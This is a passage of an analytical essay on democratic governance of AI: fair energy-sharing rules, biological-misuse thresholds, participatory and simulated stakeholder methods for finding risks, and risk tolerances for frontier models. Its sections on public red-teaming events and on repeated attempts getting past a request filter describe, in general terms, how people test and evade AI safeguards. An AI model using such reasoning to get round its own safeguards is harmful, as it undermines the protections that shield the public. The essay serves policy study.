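The main example is the renewable energy community, a group of people who jointly produce, store and trade electricity from local sources such as solar panels. Supply varies with the weather, so these communities can use AI to forecast it and to decide when batteries and electric cars should charge. The decisions also affect neighbours without solar panels, because a rule for sharing electricity can change their bills.

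Suppose such a community has 100 households, 40 of them with panels, and a surplus of 300 kilowatt-hours on a sunny afternoon. The members have voted to share any surplus fairly, and an engineer has to write software that does this. Dividing the surplus equally gives every household 3 kilowatt-hours. Dividing it among the households that produced it gives those with panels an average of 7.5 kilowatt-hours each and the other 60 nothing. An automated market gives it to the highest bidders, who will often be people with a battery or an electric car to charge. Each version could reasonably be called fair. An engineer who picks the market because it is efficient has decided for the members which version to use, though they probably disagree about which is fair.

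Real systems involve similar choices. Noorman and Swierstra note that some machine-learning models schedule car charging very efficiently but give drivers little choice about when to charge, while others give up some efficiency and use prices to allow more flexible schedules. A smart meter with a remote off switch makes it easier to offer prepaid electricity, which some customers may want, but it also gives hackers a way to cut off whole neighbourhoods. When a commercial firm supplies the software, a public question about fair distribution can become a technical problem of price optimisation, which the firm solves on its own terms.

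Himmelreich could reply that the community's vote was too vague, and that the members should have voted on the sharing rule because it was a coarse-grained decision. This is a good reply to the example, but it assumes that the members knew there was a choice to make. Many would have learned that "fairly" had three meanings only when someone began writing the software. Preferences also change. Noorman and Swierstra imagine a community that agrees to charge cars in order of arrival and later decides that doctors and other critical workers should go first. If the software cannot give anyone priority, the earlier technical choice prevents the community from carrying out its new decision.

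Himmelreich's distinction is still useful for dividing up the work if decisions are sorted by whether another reasonable technical choice would have changed who gains and who loses, rather than by how technical they look. The sharing rule clearly meets this test, while the choice of programming language almost never will. If the hiring vendor's engineers found that 6 of their 200 choices met it, consulting applicants on those 6 would take 540 person-days, compared with 18,000 for all 200. The test's weakness is that the engineers who have to apply it may not notice effects on people whose lives are unlike their own.

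*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, proposes a similar division. Residents would control objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would set technical parameters within those boundaries. In response to the complaint about cost, the paper notes that cities already pay to consult people about physical infrastructure. It calls for comparable spending on consultation about high-impact AI, scaled to the risk and weighed against the harm from bad systems and lost trust. It also acknowledges that organised interests can capture participatory bodies and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion. The energy example suggests that experts also need a way to go back to residents when a boundary turns out to have several meanings.

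### Warren's three functions and seven practices

Noorman and Swierstra take their account of what counts as democratic control from *A Problem-Based Approach to Democratic Theory* by the political scientist Warren (2017). Warren considered the long debate between rival models of democracy increasingly unproductive because each model overemphasised one feature, such as elections or deliberation. He asked instead what problems a political system has to solve to count as democratic, and suggested three. Noorman and Swierstra treat the solutions as functions that a democratic system performs.

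Empowered inclusion means the people a decision affects have real power to influence it, beyond a formal right to speak. Collective agenda and will formation turns many separate wishes into shared priorities and judgements. Collective decision capacity is the ability to make a decision that binds everyone and to carry it out. In the energy community, inclusion would require that households without panels can influence the decision. The members would form a collective will by agreeing on which kind of fairness they wanted, and they would have decision capacity if the software then applied their rule to everyone, including those who had voted against it. A community can do well on the first two and still fail on the third, for instance if the company that runs its trading platform ignores the result.

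Warren also identified seven ordinary political practices that can serve these functions. Each has weaknesses as well as strengths, so he recommends combining them.

| Practice | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising one another as equal members | Makes people willing to listen and compromise | Defining who belongs can shut others out |
| Resisting, through protest, appeals or the courts | Lets people fight exclusion and correct bad decisions | Powerful groups can use it to block democratic decisions |
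| Deliberating | Pools information and lets people revise their views | Takes time, favours people with status and can harden disagreement |
| Voting | Counts people equally and gives a quick, clear result | Hides voters' reasons and lets a majority override a minority |
| Representing | Includes people who lack the time or skill to attend | Representatives can lose the trust of those they speak for |
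| Joining a group | Gives people with a shared concern a common voice | Strong associations can crowd out weaker ones |
| Exiting | Gives an organisation a reason to listen before more people leave | Does not explain what was wrong and builds nothing in common |

Most democracies deliberate before they vote, because voting ends arguments that deliberation leaves open. A citizens' assembly combines deliberation with a form of representation. Resistance is the democratic practice closest to contestability, which the legal scholars Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor have examined in AI governance.

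Noorman and Swierstra think that Warren paid too little attention to technology, which can strengthen or weaken any of these practices. A household without the right meter produces no data, so an energy-sharing algorithm may ignore it, whatever its legal rights as a member. Automated trading between neighbours saves them from negotiating, but negotiating might have helped them agree on what was fair. Software can reliably enforce a collective decision, but if nobody understands how it works, members will struggle to object when it enforces something they did not decide.

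Noorman and Swierstra used the framework to examine five earlier proposals for democratising AI. Dan McQuillan wanted people's councils to question decisions made by machines, but did not explain who would sit on them, how they would handle disagreement or why anyone would have to listen to them. Buhmann and Fieseler proposed spreading deliberation across many bodies, such as citizen panels and interest groups. Noorman and Swierstra object that such bodies rarely have the power to enforce their conclusions and that deliberation seldom ends in consensus. Koster and colleagues had an algorithm propose ways to distribute resources, and people chose between them by majority vote, without a chance to reason with one another and change their minds. Iyad Rahwan's "society in the loop" would build society's values into algorithms, but he says little about who counts as a stakeholder or how to make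 a profit-driven company obey. Cuéllar and Huq emphasised resistance, including walk-outs and boycotts, but were less clear about how the people resisting would agree on a position.

Noorman and Swierstra criticise four of the five proposals, all except the one by Koster and colleagues, for including too little about how the public would get its decisions carried out. This is a serious omission when a private company owns the system. However, it is easy to find gaps with a list of three functions and seven practices, and a paper about voting need not describe a whole system of government. The framework also doesn't weight these functions and practices, so it cannot show whether a well-run vote makes up for poor deliberation.

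### A threshold for biological misuse

A frontier developer might promise to add strong safeguards once a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Applying the arguments of Himmelreich and of Noorman and Swierstra to this threshold goes beyond what they wrote, and they might not accept the conclusions. Himmelreich's article appeared before any company had published a safety framework, and Noorman and Swierstra were writing about electricity.

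The company does not coerce anyone in the ordinary sense by choosing that threshold. It may expose people to a risk that they never agreed to and cannot escape, but it does not order them to do anything. The threshold also does not create a scheme of social cooperation. The company relies on taxpayers and health workers to deal with any epidemic, but the scheme through which they would do so already exists. On Himmelreich's terms, the case for democratic control therefore rests on pervasive impact.

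An engineered pandemic would have a pervasive impact, but the company's decision affects only the chance of one. Suppose that setting the threshold too high adds a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 8 million people. In a world of 8 billion, each person's chance of dying rises by one in a billion, which is hard to call a pervasive impact. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000, each person's risk rises by one in a million and the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, enough that most governments would want a say in the company's decision. Whether the public has a claim to control the threshold therefore depends partly on an estimate of the risk, and at present the company usually makes that estimate. This is a good reason for someone else to check the estimate, even before anyone agrees on who should set the threshold.

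An attacker would also need materials, equipment and somewhere to work, so Himmelreich might add that the model isn't the real source of the impact. But those other conditions stay the same whether or not the company releases the model. If release makes an attack more likely, the company's decision causes that increase, although the attacker is still to blame for the attack. Setting the threshold too low can also do harm, because the company's safeguards may then block help for researchers working on vaccines.

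The threshold is coarse-grained by Himmelreich's definition, because it is a standard of performance that triggers a norm of practice. His argument therefore gives companies little support for writing their own thresholds, though it favours a legislature or regulator over a public consultation. His objection that AI governance is already democratic enough is also weak here, because the laws that require safety frameworks still let developers decide most of what the frameworks contain.

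Applying the threshold involves many fine-grained choices. Testers have to decide who counts as a novice, how long each novice may work, and which harmless laboratory tasks can stand in for making a weapon. Suppose 20% of novices complete such a task using only the internet and 30% do so with the model, in a trial large enough to rule out chance. A company that defines meaningful help as doubling the success rate will conclude that its model is below the threshold, while one that defines it as a rise of five percentage points will conclude that the model has crossed it. Both would be applying the same wording to the same data, just as the engineer's three sharing rules were all consistent with the same vote. Biologists should design the tasks, but the size of the increase that triggers safeguards determines how much risk everyone else will bear, so it belongs with the coarse-grained decisions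 even though it looks like a detail of the test.

Of Warren's three functions, current practice does worst on inclusion. Almost everyone on Earth is exposed to the risk, but only a few people at each company choose the threshold. Customers can leave, but that doesn't remove them from the danger, since someone who cancels a subscription is as vulnerable to a pandemic as before. Publishing a disagreement with a company's risk report is a mild form of resisting, but only specialists can do it.

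Some collective will formation is taking place, though mostly among insiders. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* joined together to put a shared concern on the public agenda. The national polls on slowing AI down do not show how much biological risk people would accept in return for better medicines, and the public has had no chance to work that out together.

Companies look strongest on decision capacity, since a chief executive can hold back a model without waiting for a parliament. But that capacity covers only the company's own models. If one developer adopts a strict threshold and a rival adopts a loose one, an attacker can use the rival's model. Only a rule that binds every developer able to build such a model would prevent this, and no company can impose one on its competitors.

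Some details of biological testing could help an attacker, so a public process could not discuss all of them openly, a difficulty the energy community did not face. Representing is the best suited of Warren's practices to this problem. A legislature or regulator could debate in public how large an increase in a novice's success rate is tolerable, and appoint vetted specialists to check in private whether the company's tests measure that increase. The specialists would also need a duty to report back if they find that a choice buried in the tests changes the answer.

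## Involving affected people in finding risks

Public control over risk thresholds doesn't help with harms for which nobody has thought to set a threshold. Whoever draws up the list of risks therefore influences every later decision, including any that a legislature or a citizens' assembly might take over. Frontier developers mostly work from a few categories they already know. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked whether 12 companies had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Every company scored between 0% (the framework did not mention the idea) and 10% (it barely acknowledged it). Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described how red-teaming would look for them.

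Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. Their scores also cover only published commitments, and a company may search for new risks without promising to. But if it searches privately, outsiders can't tell what it looked for or point out what it missed.

A newly suggested risk may also fail to meet a company's criteria for inclusion. OpenAI and Meta were unusual in publishing theirs, which required a harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria make sense for disasters that leave no time to respond, but they would probably exclude a harm that builds up slowly, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves because they rely on a chatbot. A statement about overreliance came first when a representative sample of Americans ranked statements about AI safety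 in 2023.

### How many people it takes to notice a harm

Only one person needs to mention a risk for a group to find it. If 1 person in 100 has the experience to notice a particular harm, a random group of 40 has a 33% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The chance is 70% for a group of 119 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000. An organiser who already suspects that hiring software could harm carers can do better than any of these random groups by inviting five carers. A group therefore doesn't have to resemble the population to find risks, but it does if the same people go on to rank them.

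Even the right participant may miss a harm if nothing prompts her to think of it. The main methods differ in what they require of participants and how much they leave to the organisers.

| Method | What participants receive | What they produce | What the organisers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writing | A topic, a type of main character and a future date | Short stories in which AI causes harm | How to sort the stories into types of harm |
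| Pairing stakeholders with actions | A story about one harm | Suggestions of who should do what | Which harms to present and which suggestions to keep |
| Public red-teaming | Access to a model | Prompts that provoked bad outputs | What counts as a failure and whether to fix it |
| Ranking survey | Pairs of statements to compare | A ranked list, sometimes with new statements | The opening statements and the rules for removing others |

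### Writing stories about harm

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected stories from 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers living in the EU. Participants read a short explanation of what generative AI could and could not do, then wrote about 300 words of fiction, set five years ahead in their own society, in which the technology harmed the news environment. Each story needed a setting, characters with goals, and a plot that led to the harm. The main character had to come from the writer's own group, so a news consumer wrote about a news consumer.

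Writing a story makes people explain how a harm happens. Someone filling in a questionnaire can just tick "job losses", but someone writing about a town whose last reporter loses her job to software has to work out who will then attend council meetings, and what the council might get away with if nobody does. The researchers read the stories, sorted the harms by theme and compared what each group of participants expected.

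The stories are evidence of what could plausibly happen, and Kieslich and colleagues do not treat them as predictions. The researchers asked for negative effects, so a story about disinformation does not show that its writer is worried about disinformation. They also offered a £2 bonus for the best 10% of stories, judged partly on creativity, which may have favoured dramatic harms over dull ones. An assessor would still have to estimate how likely each harm is.

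### Pairing stakeholders with actions

Some of the same researchers later reversed the process by having the language model GPT-4 write the stories. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), people rated its scenarios about harm to the media for severity, plausibility, magnitude and effect on vulnerable groups. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) used scenarios from that set in two online surveys to ask who should do what to mitigate the harms. The same exercise could be run as a workshop.

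In the first survey, 40 Americans each read three scenarios and proposed four stakeholder-action pairs for each, such as "schools should teach students to check AI-generated news". The researchers merged the resulting suggestions, about 480 in total, into 228 pairs involving 12 kinds of stakeholder and 41 kinds of action. In the second survey, 86 other people rated how much they agreed with a selection of the pairs and how high a priority each should have. Each pair received roughly 16 ratings.

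Participants suggested actions for more than the companies and public bodies that AI regulation usually covers. Most suggestions were for government (27%), technology companies (26%) and news publishers (21%), but some were for schools, unions and public health officials. A summary of the most frequent suggestions would have left out at least one with strong support. Only one person proposed that technology companies should need users' consent to train personalisation algorithms on them, yet raters gave the idea an average of 6.24 out of 7 for agreement and made it one of the highest priorities for its type of harm.

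The ratings are less useful for choosing between measures. Average agreement across all the pairs was 5.65 out of 7, which is easy to reach when raters don't have to weigh trade-offs. Outright bans and strict limits received the lowest ratings. Some suggestions were also risky, such as having governments punish people who share false information. Barnett and colleagues advise treating the results as material for a wider policy discussion.

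The exercise started too late to find risks, because the researchers had already chosen the ten harms. They ranked candidate harms by the earlier ratings, giving severity twice the weight of any other factor. They then replaced three of the top ten with harms that a policy expert on the team thought policy was more likely to affect. Overreliance on AI made the list only because of this substitution. The researchers also removed ideas that no policy could implement, including several that asked families and friends to look after one another. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that neither sample was representative.

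### Provoking failures in public

Public red-teaming lets outsiders test a model directly. In August 2023, people at DEF CON, a large computer security conference, attacked language models from leading developers. Adversarial Nibbler, a competition launched the month before, collected prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. An event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa in February 2024 combined red-teaming with a discussion of how AI might be used in important areas of Black life. The basic product of such events is a prompt and the harmful output it provoked, which a developer can use to train or test a filter.

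Besides adding more attempts, outsiders can recognise harms that developers miss, because whether an output is harmful often depends on who reads it. A joke or image that seems harmless to an engineer may repeat a slur that members of the targeted group would recognise at once. The events can also benefit participants, who learn how the models fail and can discuss whether they want the models used in schools or clinics. However, a developer can collect the prompts as test data without taking part in that discussion.

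Researchers who interviewed 28 professional, amateur and educational red-teamers heard doubts about both uses. A community college student at DEF CON valued the chance to shift power towards communities, but worried that companies were collecting valuable data from people who didn't understand what they were giving away. A participant in Tulsa thought the event was too advanced for a room of beginners. An industry practitioner pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how user reports, such as a thumbs-down on an answer, affect later training. People who test models outside an organised event also risk losing their accounts or being sued.

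A red-teaming result shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. If 500 people make 20 attempts each and provoke 50 harmful outputs, they succeed in 0.5% of attempts. Ordinary users, who mostly aren't trying to cause harm, would probably see a lower rate, while a determined attacker with a week to try might succeed much more often. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, therefore recommend combining red-teaming with field testing, which measures how often the failures occur in regular use.

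They also distinguish a system's immediate outputs from its second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. A single prompt can reveal a false answer within seconds, but not that a student who has received correct answers for three years no longer knows how to check them.

### Ranking risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, ran a two-week ranking survey with 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, sex, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would attend a discussion with participants and respond to the findings. According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023), participants saw two statements at a time about what AI safety should ensure and picked the one they preferred. They could also add their own statements. The software scored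 each statement by its wins and losses.

The final pool held 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and participants had written all of the top five. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization*, an account by the organisation that provided the software, presents this as proof that the public expanded the experts' agenda. That is partly true, since the organisers had planned to find risks that researchers could build tests for and learned that people cared most about oversight, understanding and governance. But some of the winning statements don't identify a risk. The joint third-placed statement asked that AI be "used to help (not hurt) people", which is hard to vote against but doesn't name anything researchers could test.

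The winning statement was that people should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, and that overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". It scored 67, against 63 for the statement in fifth place. Because the statement makes two points, we can't tell from the vote whether people were more worried about ignorance or dependence. The follow-up discussion with OpenAI clarified this a little, as one of the six participants compared AI to satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and said she could see herself becoming dependent in the same way.

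The organisers also affected the result by choosing which statements to remove. Besides duplicates, nonsense and abuse, they removed statements they considered impossible to act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. Many people now want AI development to slow down or stop, so that statement looks less eccentric than it may have done in 2023. Majority ranking can also hide risks that few participants know about. If 1% of participants know how hiring software treats career gaps and the other 99% think it a minor matter, the statement about it will lose most of its comparisons, however badly the software treats carers. An assessor should therefore read the whole list, including the low-ranked statements.

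OpenAI replied that it agreed overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It mentioned other projects for public input but did not commit to a particular test or date.

Experts produced a very different ranking in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks in their own areas of expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Assuming organisations continued their existing practices, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a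 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

They rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks. Overreliance and unsafe use came 20th, but rose to eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale did not fully capture. A scale that has to cover a million deaths probably makes a gradual loss of judgement look small, even if it affects a billion people.

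The public and the experts were therefore answering different questions, so the gap between first and 20th place does not show that either group was wrong. They also agreed more than the gap suggests, since misuse was the public's highest-ranked category of specific risk, and weapons and cyberattacks were the experts' most common top concern.

The experts judged AI users and affected people to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, with median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5. For responsibility, they gave affected people only 2 to 3, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments 4 to 5. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". That is a good reason not to make them do the work of prevention, but they should still be involved in finding risks, because they may be the first to notice a problem even if they cannot fix it.

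The panellists had professional experience or publications in the field; 68% were men and 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The 24 risks came from a taxonomy that condensed 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and the study was designed to prioritise known risks, not discover new ones.

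### What lay participants miss

People without technical training tend to notice AI failures that appear in the output. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot. They wrote 24 scenarios based on publicly reported incidents, such as a request for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and had eight specialists check which type of failure each one illustrated. Participants were widely aware of output failures such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in choices about design and release, such as how developers collect and use data.

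Lay people thought of many different risks when given a concrete situation. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people seemed to know only a narrow set of risks to society. But the format also made some risks easy to miss, because participants imagined talking to a chatbot, which draws attention to its answers. Li and colleagues left out the computing resources that AI consumes because that problem rarely shows up in a single conversation, so the survey cannot show whether people would have thought of it.

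People affected by a problem may know far more about it than the average participant. Survey respondents often overlooked data collection, but artists whose pictures had been used to train image generators protested that developers had taken their work without consent or payment. An organiser who wants to find risks in the supply of training data should therefore invite artists, writers and the workers who label data, since even a larger random sample might contain very few of them.

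Specialists will still have to find most of the risks involving engineered viruses. Lay participants can ask what would happen after an attack, for instance whether people in their town could get treatment.

### Simulated stakeholders

Finding and paying affected people is slow, so researchers have tried using AI to generate hypothetical stakeholders. In tests of *Farsight* (2024), a tool for people building AI applications, participants who saw an AI-generated stakeholder could often quickly think of harms to that person. One of the tool's suggestions was that students who did not use a mathematics tutoring app might feel left behind. Participants still had to decide whose harm counted, and they disagreed about non-users. Some considered harms to non-users crucial, while others did not think these harms belonged in the assessment.

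Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, went further and simulated a network of stakeholders for a companion chatbot. Their system starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and suggests who else the chatbot affects, repeating until no new roles appear. The simulated stakeholders then propose risks and pass them along the network, which has close-knit clusters joined by a few longer links. The system can then rank each risk by how much the stakeholders who raised it connect otherwise separate groups.

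Five AI ethicists rated the risks ranked in this way as more novel than those from a single model, by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The highest novelty rating went to a risk raised by a simulated parent, that a child might come to depend on the chatbot and fail to develop real friendships. Real people had put a related worry about overreliance at the top of the 2023 survey, so an idea may seem novel to specialists because they have not asked the people who already have it.

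Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the simulated risks helped people think. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams. Five began with risks that AI practitioners had listed in workshops, and six began with the same number of simulated risks. Each team worked outwards from the chatbot in three stages, asking at each stage what would happen next.

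| Average per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from simulated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate consequences | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-stage consequences | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-stage consequences | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with simulated risks found more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4), while the other teams found slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 against 1.0). Eleven teams and one chatbot are a small basis for a general conclusion, and a longer list of risks isn't necessarily better. The experiment compared simulated stakeholders with AI practitioners, and no team started from risks listed by real parents, clinicians or other affected people, so it cannot show that the simulation is a good substitute for them.

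The AI systems also missed more than half of the risks that practitioners had listed in their workshops, matching only 108 of 244 (44%). Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated members of marginalised groups may be caricatures, because the models learned from biased data. They say organisers must not give the results to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real people.

Better models may simulate affected people more accurately, but accuracy would not give the simulations authority to speak for those people. Suppose a simulated carer correctly predicts that hiring software will mark down career gaps, and that most carers would accept an error rate of one in ten. The employer has learned something useful, but no carer has agreed to anything. The simulation will not lose an interview if the hiring rule is bad, nobody chose it to represent them, and its operator can rewrite its instructions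 if it produces objections. A real carer can refuse, bargain, change her mind or complain later that the employer broke its promise.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the simulation before a workshop, partly to decide whom to invite. In their test, a simulated clinical pharmacist raised the risk that the chatbot would misinterpret instructions for taking medicine. An organiser who saw that result would have good reason to invite a real pharmacist and some patients who take several medicines a day.

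## Setting the level of acceptable risk

A pharmacist can point out that a chatbot might misread instructions for taking medicine, and engineers can measure how often it does, but someone still has to decide how many misread instructions are acceptable. The case for public authority is strongest for this decision, because technical skill helps less here than at any other step of risk management and the people who would bear the harm usually have no part in making it.

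AI companies mostly leave the decision implicit in their capability thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell how much risk they accept.

### Risk tolerances and capability thresholds

A risk tolerance limits the harm a model may cause in the world. For a frontier model, the limit might be adding no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. A capability threshold is instead defined by what the model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

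*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two approaches, calling a tolerance a "risk threshold". One of its examples is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage.

Their main argument for tolerances is that tolerances are more principled. A tolerance directly limits people's chance of coming to harm, which is what they care about. It also makes different dangers comparable. A government that accepts a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a disaster from a dam would need a reason to accept ten times that chance of an equally deadly disaster from an AI model.

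The main argument against tolerances is that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably. Testers cannot repeat next year 100,000 times to measure how often a pandemic occurs. A capability threshold is easier to test, because testers can give 50 novices a laboratory task and count how many finish it. But the threshold doesn't explain why one level of ability is acceptable and a slightly higher one is not.

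Capability thresholds can also go out of date. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, a model becomes more dangerous even though its test scores stay the same. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release. It describes an alternative, the outcome-based threshold, for which a company lists intolerable outcomes and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" them. But if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither uniquely enables these outcomes.

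Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk tolerances, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, they recommend using the tolerances more directly. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define tolerances, and they discuss public consultation as one way to set them.

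### From a tolerance to a safeguard

An invented example can show how a tolerance would work and which parts of the calculation the public could decide. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon that could kill a million people, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. A new model triples that chance for any group it helps. The company's safeguards block some groups from getting help, and those groups carry on with their original chance. The probability of an attack that the model adds each year is then roughly:

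attempts × baseline success × (uplift − 1) × (1 − share blocked)

The uplift, here 3, is the factor by which the model multiplies a group's chance of success. Subtracting 1 removes the risk that would exist without the model.

With no safeguards, the model adds a risk of 10 × 0.00001 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, each year. To meet a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, the company can let only 5% of the groups get help (0.00001 ÷ 0.0002), so it must block 95%. If the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, blocking half of them is enough.

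Now suppose the groups are more skilled than the company thought, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance without AI. Meeting the stricter tolerance then requires blocking 99.5%.

| Tolerance for added risk per year | Share to block if baseline is 1 in 100,000 | Share to block if baseline is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |

The public can decide which risk tolerance to apply, but a vote cannot change the baseline risk, which depends on how skilled attackers are. Biologists and intelligence analysts have to estimate that baseline, and their estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

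Their uncertainty leads to another value judgement. Suppose the experts think the two baselines are equally likely. If the authority wants the average added risk to meet the stricter tolerance, the company must block 99.1% of the groups, because the worse baseline accounts for most of the expected harm. If the authority wants to meet the tolerance even under the worse baseline, the company must block 99.5%. Experts can calculate both figures, but the choice between them depends on how cautious people want to be.

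The formula leaves out factors that could matter a great deal. For example, if news of the model inspires ten more groups to try, and all of them continue after the model refuses to help, their attempts alone add a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack, so even perfect blocking would not meet the stricter tolerance.

The share of groups blocked also differs from the share of requests blocked. If a filter stops 95% of requests, a group that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). A company that reports only how many requests it refuses has not shown that it meets either tolerance.

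### What companies have published

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who found that companies had made almost no commitments to look for new kinds of risk, also examined how companies decided what risk to accept. In December 2025, they scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

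None of the frameworks gave a tolerance that combined a probability with a severity, though some companies did specify the severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But without a probability, nobody can tell whether a company would accept a 1-in-100 chance of such harm or only a 1-in-a-billion chance.

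The frameworks also lacked measurable targets for safeguards against misuse. For example, no company had promised that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) would succeed. So even if a legislature set the missing risk tolerance, it could not tell from the frameworks whether a company would meet it.

No company documented a process for choosing a risk tolerance. Almost all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance, a criterion that included public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it mentioned using research and information shared through industry forums.

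OpenAI and Anthropic had also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already released similar capabilities without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from its own model would be small. In the bioweapon example, if a rival's unprotected model already triples every group's chance of success, a second model that gives the same help adds no risk, even if its developer blocks nobody. Each company could truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, while the public lived with an added risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. A public authority would therefore need to limit the combined risk from all models as well as the risk each one adds.

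Companies can also change their thresholds when they like. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

The standard was deliberately demanding, so a low score does not prove that a company makes reckless decisions. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores date from 2025, and Anthropic's was for a May 2025 version of its framework. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, but its own executives still make the final decision.

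### How physicists judged the risk of destroying the Earth

Scientists have set a risk tolerance for everyone before. In 1999, before experiments began at a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in space, where similar collisions occur naturally. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of them, and stars do not seem to be turning into strange matter at any significant rate. The groups used these observations to calculate upper limits on the risk.

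One group calculated an upper limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life and called it safe. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He multiplied that limit by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, whatever it might contribute to physics.

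The other group had written that its weaker limits, one of which was about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, the group removed such reassurances, revised its figures and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments, based partly on the original report. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

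Kent did not think the collider was likely to destroy the Earth. The true risk could be below the upper limit, and he accepted that it might be zero. He objected that the people in charge of a facility had chosen the scientists who judged its safety, and that those scientists had applied their own standards of acceptable risk. He wanted society to agree on limits well before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

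His paper also shows how much the limit depends on the reasoning behind it.

| Reasoning | Upper limit on the chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| The physicist Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb tests | 3 in 1 million |
| No greater than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid | about 1 in 1 billion per year |
| Fewer than one expected death | about 1 in 6 billion |
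| Consistent with British rules on radioactive waste | about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year |
| The same rules, but counting future generations | about 1 in 10²² per year |

The British rules aimed to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million per year. Kent scaled this limit up to the world's population. He acknowledged that the result might be too strict once people considered the benefits of an experiment, and that many thoughtful people found the comparison with asteroids reasonable. Physics cannot determine which of these limits is right. Compton's may have had little basis, since his colleague Hans Bethe suspected that he had made it up "off the top of his head".

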